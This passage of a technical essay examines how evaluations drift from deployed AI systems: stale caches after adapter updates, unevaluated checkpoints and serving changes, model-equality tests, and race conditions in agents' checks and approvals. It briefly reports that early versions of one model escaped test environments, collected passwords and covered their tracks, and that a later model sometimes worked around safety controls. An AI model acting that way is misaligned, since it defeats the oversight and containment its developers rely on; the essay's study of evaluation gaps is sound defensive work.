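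Over 32 consecutive updates, this meant recomputing an average of 5.44% of the layers. It reduced the divergence by 92.4% compared with keeping the old cache, and reduced cache maintenance time by 93.2% compared with recomputing the whole cache. The model's most likely next token matched the one produced with a new cache in 94% of cases, up from 84%.

| Approach | After an update | Main result | Main limitation |
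|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute (Liu and colleagues) | Rejects old entries and prepares popular ones early | 25.6% less prefill time for the slowest first requests | Most of the prompt still has to wait |
| Migrate (Huang and colleagues) | Converts old entries to the new version | Updates 69 times as fast with 32 conversations | Works only for restricted adapters |
| Repair (Cao and colleagues) | Recomputes the layers most likely to matter | 92.4% less divergence with 5.44% of layers | Knowingly keeps some outdated layers |

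The percentages are not comparable with one another, because the researchers used different models and hardware and measured different things.

Another option is to design the adapter so that most of the cache never depends on it. Li and colleagues use adapters that take effect only after a particular sequence of tokens. The keys and values cached before that sequence are the same as the original model's, so all such adapters can share them. This made responses up to 58 times as fast when a system switched between adapters in long conversations. They did not study updates, but a new version of such an adapter should also leave the earlier part of the cache valid.

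These adapter studies measured speed, task scores and how closely the output matched the output from a new cache. None tested safety, for example whether a model with an outdated cache complies with dangerous requests more often.

If the 32 updates had taught a model to refuse dangerous requests, a long conversation that kept its old cache might have lost the effect of that training, just as it lost the gains on HotpotQA. An evaluation that starts each test with an empty cache would miss this, because it tests only the new adapter with a new cache, while some users would get the new adapter with an old one. To test for this, engineers could start long conversations under the old adapter, install the update and then send the dangerous requests.

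## When the evaluated model is not the deployed model

An empty cache is only one way an evaluation can differ from the service users get. Developers often keep working on a model while they evaluate it, and after release they run it for months on software and hardware that engineers keep updating.

Suppose the company that supplies the shop's model finishes its safety evaluation on 1 May, trains the model for another week and releases it on 20 May. The check-use window, from the evaluation to the release, lasts at least 19 days. The verdict covers the 1 May weights, but customers get the 8 May weights. If nothing in the release process compares the two sets of weights, this is silent decoupling. The shop relies on the same verdict for every later answer, so by mid-October the window is more than five months long.

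### What can change after an evaluation

The behaviour that users see depends on much more than the weights:

| Part of the service | Example of a change | Possible effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer adds a week of training | The model refuses less often or becomes more capable |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) | An engineer cuts a rule to save space | The model stops following that rule |
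| Tools | The shop's assistant can now change delivery addresses | A mistake can send a parcel to a thief |
| Sampling settings (how the software picks each token) | The operator allows more randomness | Rare answers become more common |
| Numerical precision | The operator stores the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 | Small errors change some of the tokens |
| Hardware-specific code | The operator moves the model to another type of chip | The new code rounds differently or has a bug |
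| Filters | The operator relaxes a filter that blocks too much | More harmful requests reach the model |

The serving software alone can change a model's results substantially. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on six serving programs with the same weights, prompts and hardware. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems on the reference program and 61.9% on another, Ollama. Much of the gap came from Ollama's defaults, which added an extra token to the start of each prompt and penalized repetition. The repetition penalty interfered with step-by-step reasoning, and turning it off raised the score by 11.7 points.

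The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. This result is for one small model, but it means a safety score can depend on software that nobody chose with safety in mind.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers usually publish a system card or model card that describes a new model's tests and safeguards. In the card for Grok 4 Fast, xAI (2025) stated that it had run all the evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint". A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in training. The phrase "near-final" does not specify how much training followed or whether it could have affected refusals. xAI also added a fixed system prompt and input filters to the version it offered other companies for use in their programs.

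Outside evaluators have faced the same problem. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, received an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025, according to a copy of METR's report on the Longterm Wiki. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version.

In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI explained why it considered such a gap small. The section *Scope of testing* lists a near-final checkpoint and the release of 5 December. According to OpenAI, both had the same base model, and the later changes were incremental, mainly to make the model better at following instructions and formats. OpenAI compared the versions and judged on that basis that its earlier test results still applied, so this was not silent decoupling, but readers of the card could still be misled.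 On some of the card's benchmarks, o1 appeared to perform worse than the preview version. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an OpenAI employee explaining that the company had not run those benchmarks on the released model.

OpenAI's reason is stronger for some tests than for others. A model's knowledge of chemistry comes largely from its base model, but whether it refuses a dangerous request depends heavily on later training, which is the part that changed. *Overview*, an independent summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from the US company Anthropic, reports that earlier versions broke out of their test environments, collected passwords and covered up what they had done, and that the final model did so far less. Testing only an early checkpoint would have overstated the final model's danger. But further training can also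 make a model more capable, in which case an early test would understate the danger.

The evaluated and deployed models can also have the same weights but different configurations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic tested the final versions unless otherwise noted, and chose which product to test based on whether it wanted to measure the model's underlying abilities or what most users experience. Some outside evaluators received other versions, with or without training to avoid harm.

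OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 without its surrounding safeguards to make sure that the model's own responses to requests for disallowed content met the company's standard. This is cautious as long as the safeguards can only reduce harm, but it doesn't show how well they work. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat application improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. A customer who uses the model without those instructions may get worse behaviour than tests of the application suggest.

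Safeguards can distort a test of abilities, too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes outside evaluations of Fable 5, an earlier model, in which filters flagged some of the test prompts. When this happened in Anthropic's own applications, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who missed that entry would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

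### Names that refer to changing versions

Customers choose a model by name. An alias such as "latest" can later refer to a different version, just as the path /tmp/X came to refer to a different file, while a dated snapshot should always refer to the same version. If the shop evaluates its assistant under an alias in May and the supplier points the alias to a new model in July, the assistant keeps running without an error, but the evaluation no longer covers it.

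A model's scores can change while its name stays the same. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, OpenAI said that its figures for older models came from the latest versions of those models and might differ slightly from the figures published at launch.

A snapshot may fix only the weights, so the supplier can still change the serving software, hardware or filters. Pape and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators record the exact model name, the date, all settings and any system fingerprint, a code some suppliers use to identify their current setup. For models hosted by others, they advise repeating important evaluations and treating the results as valid only for the time they were run. A hash would identify the weights more reliably, but customers cannot compute one without access to the weights.

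### Testing which model a service runs

Customers can still compare a model's answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from a reference model P and from the service Q. Let k count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

D(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

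where p and p′ are answers from P, q and q′ are answers from Q, and E means the average. If both sources run the same model with the same settings, the three averages are equal and D is zero. Otherwise, answers from one source tend to match each other better than they match answers from the other source, and D rises. To allow for chance, the researchers repeatedly compute D for two samples that both come from P. They report a difference only if the service's D is larger than 95% of those values.

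With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for watermarked models and models compressed to lower precision. It detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers much less often. It detected light additional training more than half the time, even after only 42 steps. In one experiment, light training on computer code measurably changed even how the model continued Wikipedia articles.

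In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, this time with a stricter threshold. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The test doesn't show why, and the cause could as easily be compression or a faulty setting as a different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The shop could use the same method to compare a service's current answers with its answers from May, without needing access to the weights.

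A dishonest supplier can make detection harder by using another model for only some answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test did no better than chance when a compressed model supplied 20% of the answers. A supplier could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Token probabilities contain more information than text, but many suppliers withhold them, and the probabilities vary slightly with software and hardware even for the same model.

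Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments the most robust solution. These are protected areas of a processor that can prove which code and weights they are running. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced total output by less than 3%, although users waited 16% longer for the first token. But the supplier has to adopt the system, and customers have to trust the chip maker.

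Honest suppliers cause a different difficulty because they choose their own settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the claimed model themselves and score how unusual each answer from the service would be for it:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. Hₜ is the expected surprise and σₜ² is its variance. The researchers first adjust the temperature, which controls randomness, until the batch's scores are centred on zero. This corrects for most of the effect of a supplier's settings, which tend to shift all answers together. They then count the answers that score above 3, since another model's answers tend to remain unusual at any temperature.

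On 26 honest services, the method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute supplied 10% of 200 answers, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the settings where Mei and colleagues also ran a version of the older test, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, the older test caught none. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting with long answers, the method caught it at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. This is a serious limit here because a server that missed an update would be running the previous release.

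These methods look for fraud, which is a slightly different problem from an outdated evaluation. Mei and colleagues count compressed weights and repetition penalties as honest choices, so their test is designed to allow them. But a repetition penalty can lower a model's scores, as it did on Ollama. *CertClaim* (2026) criticizes earlier tests because they flag an honest supplier's change of settings as a substitution. That alarm would be useful to the shop, since the evaluation may not cover the new settings.

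The same criticism applies to *AgentProv* (2026), which identifies a model by the tools it picks when several would do the same job. It distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its tests, but a new system prompt might also change which tools a model picks. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, cautions that passing the equality test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

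### Faults that ordinary evaluations missed

In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse, although Anthropic had not intended to change the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had configured for much longer prompts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
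- On 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip began to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked questions in English saw Thai characters in the answers.
- The same week, engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed an older workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. It had been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. The software sometimes dropped the most probable token.

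Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The faults also affected different platforms at different rates, and the compiler fault could appear or disappear depending on which debugging tools were on. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. An evaluation on a separate test server could not have found the misrouted requests.

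These were quality problems, and Anthropic did not report that they made Claude less safe. They were still cases of silent decoupling, because no check compared the configuration that had passed evaluation with the one serving some users.

Something similar happened in spring 2026, when changes to the product around the model made Claude Code worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces part of the problem to a new line in the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the line four days after release.

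Another change was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a long pause, but instead deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Tests missed this partly because an unrelated internal experiment made the fault hard to reproduce. Anthropic has since decided that more of its staff should use the exact public version.

### Which changes should trigger a new test

Developers could reply that most later changes are small and that repeating every test for each one would cost too much. METR makes a careful version of this argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create a risk that a model could automate AI research, or copy itself and operate beyond human control. The new model had no critical changes in what it could access, how it was built or what its training rewarded. METR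 also measured its ability on software tasks and found it in line with the existing trend.

This works because METR's original verdict covered a range of future versions and gave conditions for staying within it. The approach gives weaker support for applying a refusal test's results to a changed model, and it doesn't help with changes nobody knows about. The size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect, as the repetition penalty and the 25-word limit showed.

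Cheap retests have a limit of their own. During internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. If a behaviour occurs independently with probability p in each test, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model shows a behaviour on 1 in 10,000 prompts, a test needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A retest of a few hundred prompts can catch a broad change in refusals, but would probably miss a new behaviour this rare.

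It therefore makes sense to match the retest to the change:

| Change | Reasonable retest |
|---|---|
| New weights, or an alias that now refers to another model | Refusals, dangerous capabilities and behaviour as an agent, unless an earlier verdict explicitly covers such an update |
| New tool or wider permissions | What the model does with the new access, including under attack |
| System prompt, sampling settings or reasoning time | A broad automated set of safety tests |
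| Precision, serving software or hardware | A comparison with the evaluated setup, plus a short set of jailbreak and refusal tests |
| Filters | The complete service, with both harmful and harmless requests |

Some developers already do part of this. Anthropic said after the spring faults that it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. OpenAI published a separate card with new safety results for an August 2026 update of GPT-5.6. But coverage is uneven. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* points out that the card released with GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, and proposes that a small outside team run standard tests on every major release that lacks a substantial card. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested earlier Anthropic systems at several stages of development but did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release,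 according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

There is little public evidence on how much these gaps matter for safety. The best-documented faults concern quality, and developers rarely publish results from the same safety tests on both the checkpoint they evaluated and the model they released. Such results would show which kinds of change developers can safely make without retesting.

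## Agents that act after the world has changed

An agent can act on outdated information even when the company has released exactly the model it evaluated, because agents depend on records, web pages and budgets that other people and programs keep changing. Suppose an agent reads that a ticket costs $500, under the user's $600 limit, and decides to buy it. If the price rises to $700 while the model is still reasoning, the agent pays $700 without checking the new price against the limit.

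### Between two tool calls

Many tasks require an agent to read something with one tool and then act on it with another. Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench to study this pattern. They started from AgentDojo, an existing set of 97 tasks in simulated banking, chat, travel and office software. Removing tasks with a single tool call and tasks about planted instructions left 66. They reviewed these by hand and found 56 in which a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could change in between.

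That number includes every task in which a change could invalidate what the agent read, even if nothing changes during a run, so it measures opportunities for error.

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences:

- Prompt rewriting rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check something first and act on it later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring looks for risky pairs of tools. The model GPT-4o labels the pairs in advance, and the monitor halts the agent when it is about to complete one.
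- Tool fusing combines the two calls of a risky pair into one operation, so the model does not stop to reason in between.

The monitor found only 25% of the vulnerable tasks when it examined the benchmark's own sequences of calls, and 14% when it examined the sequences the agent planned. GPT-4o labelled the pairs from the tools' descriptions alone, whereas the researchers also considered the user's request and the agent's plan. For example, reading a calendar and then adding a meeting is risky if the user asked for a free hour, but much less so if the user chose the time.

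With all three defences in place, the average gap between the two calls fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 of 66 plans (83%) that were vulnerable. It may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about 8, and 8 out of 66 is 12%. If so, most vulnerable runs went uncounted before and after the defences were added, and the drop to 8% is a poor measure of the real improvement.

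The shorter gap is the more useful result, since it cuts the risk from random changes by about 95%. But fusing works only when ordinary code can connect the two calls. The shop could fuse "look for an earlier refund" with "pay if there is none", but not "read the complaint" with "pay if it sounds genuine", because the model has to judge the complaint between the two calls.

### When the page changes before the click

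Agents that operate a screen leave longer gaps between observing and acting. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports an average of 6.51 seconds from screenshot to action on ten desktop tasks, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

A change during that time matters only if it affects the action. Jiang and colleagues express this as a condition on the action's target. Let s be the page when the agent looks at it, s′ the page when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) the element or value that action a refers to on page s. An error occurs when

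s ≠ s′ and Bind(a, s) ≠ Bind(a, s′)

A new advertisement at the bottom of the page meets the first part of the condition but not the second. A pop-up that covers the "Continue" button meets both, because a click at the same position now lands on the pop-up.

The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages of their own, which changed on a fixed schedule, and on five live websites, including Amazon and Yahoo Finance. Each agent failed either every case of a given type or none of them:

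| Type of change | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket price rises above the user's limit | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that handled layout changes identify a button by its place in the page's underlying structure. The other seven click at screen coordinates, including Midscene, which failed even though it reads the page's structure. Identifying a button by structure is like using a file descriptor in Unix, while clicking at coordinates is like using a path name. A reference to the button keeps leading to the same button, but it does not protect the agent if the price next to it changes.

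These failures are not equally serious. Buying a ticket above the user's limit costs money. In two of the live cases, the agent only had to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin. These prices change every few seconds, so an agent that takes ten seconds to answer will often give an old figure. A website checks passwords and rejects an expired one, so that failure isn't silent, but the agent may keep retrying and never get in.

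Jiang and colleagues also built a defence called pre-execution validation. While the model reasons, a monitor records changes to the page's structure, text and layout. Just before the agent acts, the program checks this record. If it contains any changes, the program cancels the action and alerts the user.

They added the defence to one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed in every case without the defence and in none with it. Without the defence, a prompt warning about changing pages made no measurable difference. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

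About 0.13 seconds still pass between the last check and the click. If planning time is equally likely to be anything between a and b seconds, and the remaining window lasts w seconds, even the best-timed change falls into the window with a probability of only

w / (b − a)

Planning took roughly 10 to 15 seconds in these tests, so the formula gives 2.6%. In two sets of 1,000 trials with deliberately timed changes, the researchers hit the window twice in one set and three times in the other. Closing the window completely would require new browser features. They propose one that would let an agent submit a click together with a condition, such as the identity of the button. The browser would carry out the click only if the condition still held, as in a compare-and-swap operation.

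The perfect score does not show how often the defence would interrupt an agent needlessly. All 14 cases contained a relevant change, and none included the harmless changes that Zheng and colleagues used as a control. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshing advertisements can trigger needless alerts, but did not measure how many. Xu found the opposite problem in a guard that only compares screenshots, which misses changes with no visible trace.

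### Starting again or updating the action

An agent that detects a change can make things worse by looking at the new screen and starting again. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, studied this with harmless tasks, such as clicking a balloon that drifts across the screen. When the screen waited for the agent, it hit the balloon every time. When the balloon kept moving at eight pixels a second, the agent always answered before the deadline but missed every time because it aimed at the balloon's old position. A test on a frozen screen would therefore give a perfect score to an agent that always misses in real use.

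Such failures can have different causes even when the response time is the same. In two runs of another task, the agent had to click a notification before it disappeared, and both times the click arrived 400 milliseconds after the screenshot. In one run, the notification disappeared after the agent had committed to the click, so only faster delivery could have helped. In the other, it disappeared before the agent committed, but the latest screenshot still showed it, so the agent needed a more recent view.

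Chen and Wang then compared three responses to a change. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials with the model Qwen3.8-27B:

| Change on the screen | Keep the original action | Run the model again | Update only the position or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once and stays there | 0 | 99 | 100 |
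| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Rerunning the model added up to 6.1 seconds, and by then the balloon had moved. When the balloon moved at two pixels a second, the original click would still have hit, so rerunning the model turned a success into a failure. Rerunning the model worked only when the screen changed once and then stayed the same. Updating the position took about a thousandth of a second.

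If the planned action has become wrong, the agent needs a new decision rather than a quick update. This happened in one task when a trading signal reversed while the model was reasoning. If the agent updates an action after a guardrail has approved it, the approval does not cover the updated version, so the guardrail has to check that version too.

### Two transfers and one budget

Two agents can break a shared limit together even if each one's action would be acceptable on its own. Peng and Wu illustrate this with a team that may spend ten credits a day and has already spent nine:

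1. Agent A asks to transfer one credit from Alice's account. The policy program reads a total of nine, adds one and allows the transfer.
2. Before that transfer takes effect, agent B asks to transfer one credit from Bob's account. The program reads nine again and allows this transfer too.
3. Both transfers take effect, and the team has spent eleven credits.

Each verdict was correct for the total the program read. In the shop's earlier problem with its daily refund count, one update overwrote another, so the final count was too low. Here the final total of eleven is accurate. Updating the total atomically would not have prevented the overspending, because the program had already compared the old total with the limit.

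A database that checks for conflicting changes to accounts would not detect the problem either, because one transfer changes Alice's account and the other changes Bob's. The conflict arises because one transfer writes the team total after the other transfer's policy check has read it.

Peng and Wu define a correctness condition that rules this out, called policy-state serializability. Operations may overlap in time, but the outcome must match what would have happened if they had run one after another in some order, with each policy decision made immediately before its own action. Let Sᵢ be the policy data before operation i in that order, P the policy and E the effect of an action. Then

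decision i = P(request i, Sᵢ)

Sᵢ₊₁ = E(Sᵢ, request i) if the decision is "allow"

Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ if the decision is "deny"

An operation that finished before another began must also come before it in the order. In the example, whichever transfer goes first raises the total to ten, so the policy must deny the other. No order allows both transfers, so the outcome with eleven credits violates the condition.

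Their prototype, MasuGate, enforces the condition by protecting the policy data from the check until the action takes effect:

1. The people who maintain a tool declare in advance which policy data each rule and each action involve. Both transfers, for instance, involve the same team's budget.
2. When an agent requests an action, MasuGate locks those data.
3. It evaluates the policy on the current values.
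4. If the policy allows the action, MasuGate carries it out, updates the data and releases the lock.

Agent B now waits briefly, and then the program reads a total of ten and denies the transfer. Another team's transfer uses a different lock and does not wait. The agent also never receives a separate "allow" that it could use later.

In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. MasuGate let exactly 50 through. With no coordination, an average of 79 went through. The result was similar, at 81, when the application looked up the total and passed it to Cedar, an existing program for evaluating written policies. Cedar applied the rule correctly to the total it received, but the total could change before the transfer.

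Whether MasuGate is faster than a system with one lock for everything depends on how long each action takes. When actions added no delay of their own, MasuGate completed 88.9 actions a second, 13% fewer than the single-lock system. When each action took ten milliseconds, MasuGate completed 86.4 a second and the single-lock system completed only 52.7, because its lock made unrelated actions wait for each other.

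A database transaction written for this one policy was slightly faster than MasuGate at ten milliseconds. But with such a transaction, every policy change requires changing the code that moves the money. For five typical policy changes, the researchers had to edit 22 lines of that code, compared with 4 lines of code and 18 lines of separate policy text in MasuGate.

They also simulated a purchasing department in which 256 scripted workflows shared budgets and stock, and some had to wait for approval. They compared MasuGate with two other programs for governing agents. These are averages over five runs:

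| System | Completed orders | Orders that were still valid on completion |
|---|---|---|
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| MasuGate | 70.6 | 70.6 |

Microsoft's toolkit checked each agent's daily cost limit and charged the cost in one atomic step, and no agent exceeded that limit. It checked team budgets and stock separately, before the purchase took effect, and in every run one team and one stock item exceeded their limits.

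MasuGate's guarantee holds only if every change to the policy data goes through MasuGate, so an employee who edits the database directly can still invalidate a decision. Another limit is that many outside services cannot take part in a database transaction. Peng and Wu suggest reserving the budget before calling such a service, but they have not built or tested this.

### Approvals that wait for a person

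Locks are less practical when a manager takes hours to approve a purchase, so Peng and Wu tested four ways to handle the wait, using a one-second delay in place of the manager. While one transfer waited for approval, 16 unrelated transfers arrived, along with one that competed for the same budget:

| Method | Unrelated transfers | Competing transfer | Waiting transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything | Have to wait | Has to wait | Goes through |
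| Check again after approval | Go through | Goes through first | Fails the second check |
| Lock only the team's budget | Go through | Waits, then fails | Goes through |
| Reserve the amount | Go through | Fails at once | Goes through |

Checking again prevents overspending, but the manager may approve a purchase that the system then refuses. In a larger test, in which competitors kept arriving for the same budgets, the system refused every purchase that had been waiting for approval. Reservations let all of these purchases go through, but slowed unrelated transfers. With 64 teams, 12.4% of the unrelated transfers finished within the one-second wait, compared with 18.0% when the system only checked again.

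Reservations work for countable things, such as money, stock or seats. A file has no amount to set aside, so an approval to change it needs another kind of protection. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in DSH, a research prototype from the Chinese company DeepSeek, where they had seen an approved write replace another session's newer work.

Eight episodes with live models varied what happened to the approval, but only one tested an approval that remained in force after the file had changed. In that episode, DSH overwrote the newer revision. Three other episodes failed before there was anything to approve. When the approval did not go through, for example because the user cancelled or rejected it, DSH correctly withheld the write.

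DSH therefore followed one of two necessary rules and lacked the other:

- If someone has revoked the approval, refuse the write.
- If the file has changed since the approval, refuse the write, even if nobody has revoked anything.

A person has to revoke an approval, usually on purpose, but the target of an approval can change without anyone thinking about the approval. If the shop's manager withdraws permission for a refund, the agent should not issue it. If a colleague settles the claim overnight, the approval still stands but refers to an order that has since changed, which is a reason for the agent to show the manager the new details and ask again.

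To enforce the second rule, Zhang and colleagues stored the file's revision number with each approval and compared it with the current number before writing. They call this revision-bound dispatch and tested it separately on 300 scripted cases:

| Situation | Cases | Without the comparison | With the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| File changed after approval | 160 | All overwrote newer work | All blocked |
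| File did not change | 40 | All written correctly | All written correctly |
| File changed and the user approved again | 100 | All written correctly | All written correctly |

The perfect result is less surprising than it looks, because the scripts changed exactly the number that the program compares. The comparison blocked none of the 140 valid writes, which served as the control. In a further simulation with 4,000 episodes and varying delays, the program undid newer work 1,502 times without the comparison and never with it. The comparison again blocked no valid writes.

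The comparison and the write again have to form one atomic step. A time limit on approvals is one possible response to the staleness that Shraga and colleagues measured, but it cannot replace the comparison. A short limit would reject careful reviews that took too long, and a long one would accept approvals even when a quick edit had changed the state since the review.

However, comparing the target's revision would not have protected the team's budget. Alice's account had not changed before the first transfer, and Bob's had not changed before the second, so both transfers would have passed. The comparison needed to include the team's total.

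An agent can also act before the user has approved anything. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a since-fixed flaw in older versions of Claude Code that could let a project's code run before the user accepted a dialog about trusting that project. The code could run before the check was complete, just as text can be shown while a parallel guardrail is still checking it.

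### How often this happens in deployment

The scripted tests show that these failures occur, but not how often they occur in deployment, because the researchers arranged the changes. Jiang and colleagues timed the changes on their own pages to happen after the agent observed the page and before it clicked, and they chose live websites that change often. Peng and Wu sent 256 transfers to one budget. Zhang and colleagues arranged for the second session to write to the same file.

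The failure rate in real use would also depend on how often something changes during the window and how often that change matters. Suppose the page changes before 2% of an agent's clicks, and one change in ten moves the target. An agent that failed every layout case in the browser study would then misclick 0.2% of the time. Over a 50-click task, its chance of at least one misclick would be about 10%. No published study reports these two frequencies for agents in everyday use.

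*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers added a small second model that watches the screen continuously, interrupts the agent's reasoning when a new dialog appears, and cancels an action whose target has disappeared. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, the agent's success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%. On 100 desktop tasks from a standard benchmark, it rose from 66.3% to 68.0%, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

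Cancelling outdated actions helped only modestly, which suggests that they don't often ruin ordinary desktop tasks. This evidence is rough because the second model also changed how long the agent waited between steps, and because a benchmark task can succeed despite a misclick that would have mattered on a live account.

The closest thing to field evidence is *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), an empirical study of failures in programs that operate graphical interfaces. It attributes 26.3% of the failures to screen information that was outdated, did not exist or did not belong to the live target. This category is broader than silent decoupling. For example, it includes a desktop agent that always reported a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size, and nothing checked that value. The figure is a share of known failures, so it doesn't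 show how often an agent's actions go wrong.

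## Versioned state: tying a verdict to what was checked

The comparison that stopped DSH from overwriting newer files is one form of a general remedy, which is to attach a version token to each verdict. The token (a number, hash or snapshot identifier) identifies the version that was checked. A system can then act on a frozen copy of that version, which ensures that the check and the decision use the same state. Alternatively, it can let the state keep changing and compare the token with the current version at commit.

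### Freezing the checked copy

Freezing suits things that the decision uses without changing, such as model weights, a program or a refund policy. The usual token is a cryptographic hash of the content. With the common SHA-256 function, any particular pair of different files has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of sharing a hash, and finding any two different files that share one would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

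Suppose the shop's engineers package the guardrail as a container image, a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run. They test the image under the tag "guardrail:stable" and tell the servers to run "guardrail:stable". A tag is a movable name, like a file path. If a colleague moves it to a newer build after the test, the servers run a build that nobody tested. The image's digest is a hash of its content, so the engineers should approve and deploy the digest:

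```
image = fetch("guardrail:stable")
d = digest(image)
if tests_pass(image):
    deploy(d)        # not deploy("guardrail:stable")
```

Zheng and colleagues pinned the language models in their experiments by digest, so they could repeat the tests on other hardware and know that the weights were the same.

A digest covers only the bytes that went into it. If the image downloads its rules when it starts, the digest can match while the rules differ from the tested ones. Data records also need one fixed format before hashing, because reordering a record's fields changes its hash.

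Freezing the order record would not have prevented the second refund on order 1182, because the payment came out of the live account. Some systems therefore combine both strategies. *REVISE* (2026) handles revisions that arrive while agents are working. It runs each attempt on an unchanging snapshot, records what the agent read, and puts later revisions in a journal. At commit, the system compares the new journal entries with the agent's reads, under a lock that also blocks further revisions. It holds back the effects of the agent's tool calls until that check succeeds.

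### Comparing versions at commit

Database designers call the second strategy optimistic concurrency control. A program assumes conflicts are rare, works without locks, and checks for conflicts only at the end. Kung and Robinson published this method in 1981, and *Authority at Commit Time* applies it to agents that may work for hours from one reading of the state. The paper's read set, the list of everything the work relied on, includes the versions of the model, prompts, tools and verifier as well as the data.

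For the refund, the method looks like this:

```
order, v = read_with_version("order 1182")
if guardrail(order) == "pass":
    atomically:
        if current_version("order 1182") == v:
            record_refund("order 1182")    # also raises the version
        else:
            stop and check again
```

In a database, one statement can carry out the whole atomic part:

```
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = true, version = version + 1
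WHERE id = 1182 AND version = 17
```

The statement is a compare-and-swap on a record, so it matches no row and changes nothing if the employee's refund has already raised the version to 18.

Web services can do the same over HTTP. A server labels the current version of a resource with an ETag, and the client sends that label back in an If-Match header with its update. http.dev's *If-Match* explains that if two clients edit the same version, only the first write succeeds, and the second gets "412 Precondition Failed". Kubernetes, a system for running containers, gives every object a resourceVersion. According to support.tools' *kubernetes apply client side vs server side*, Kubernetes rejects an update whose resourceVersion no longer matches the stored one.

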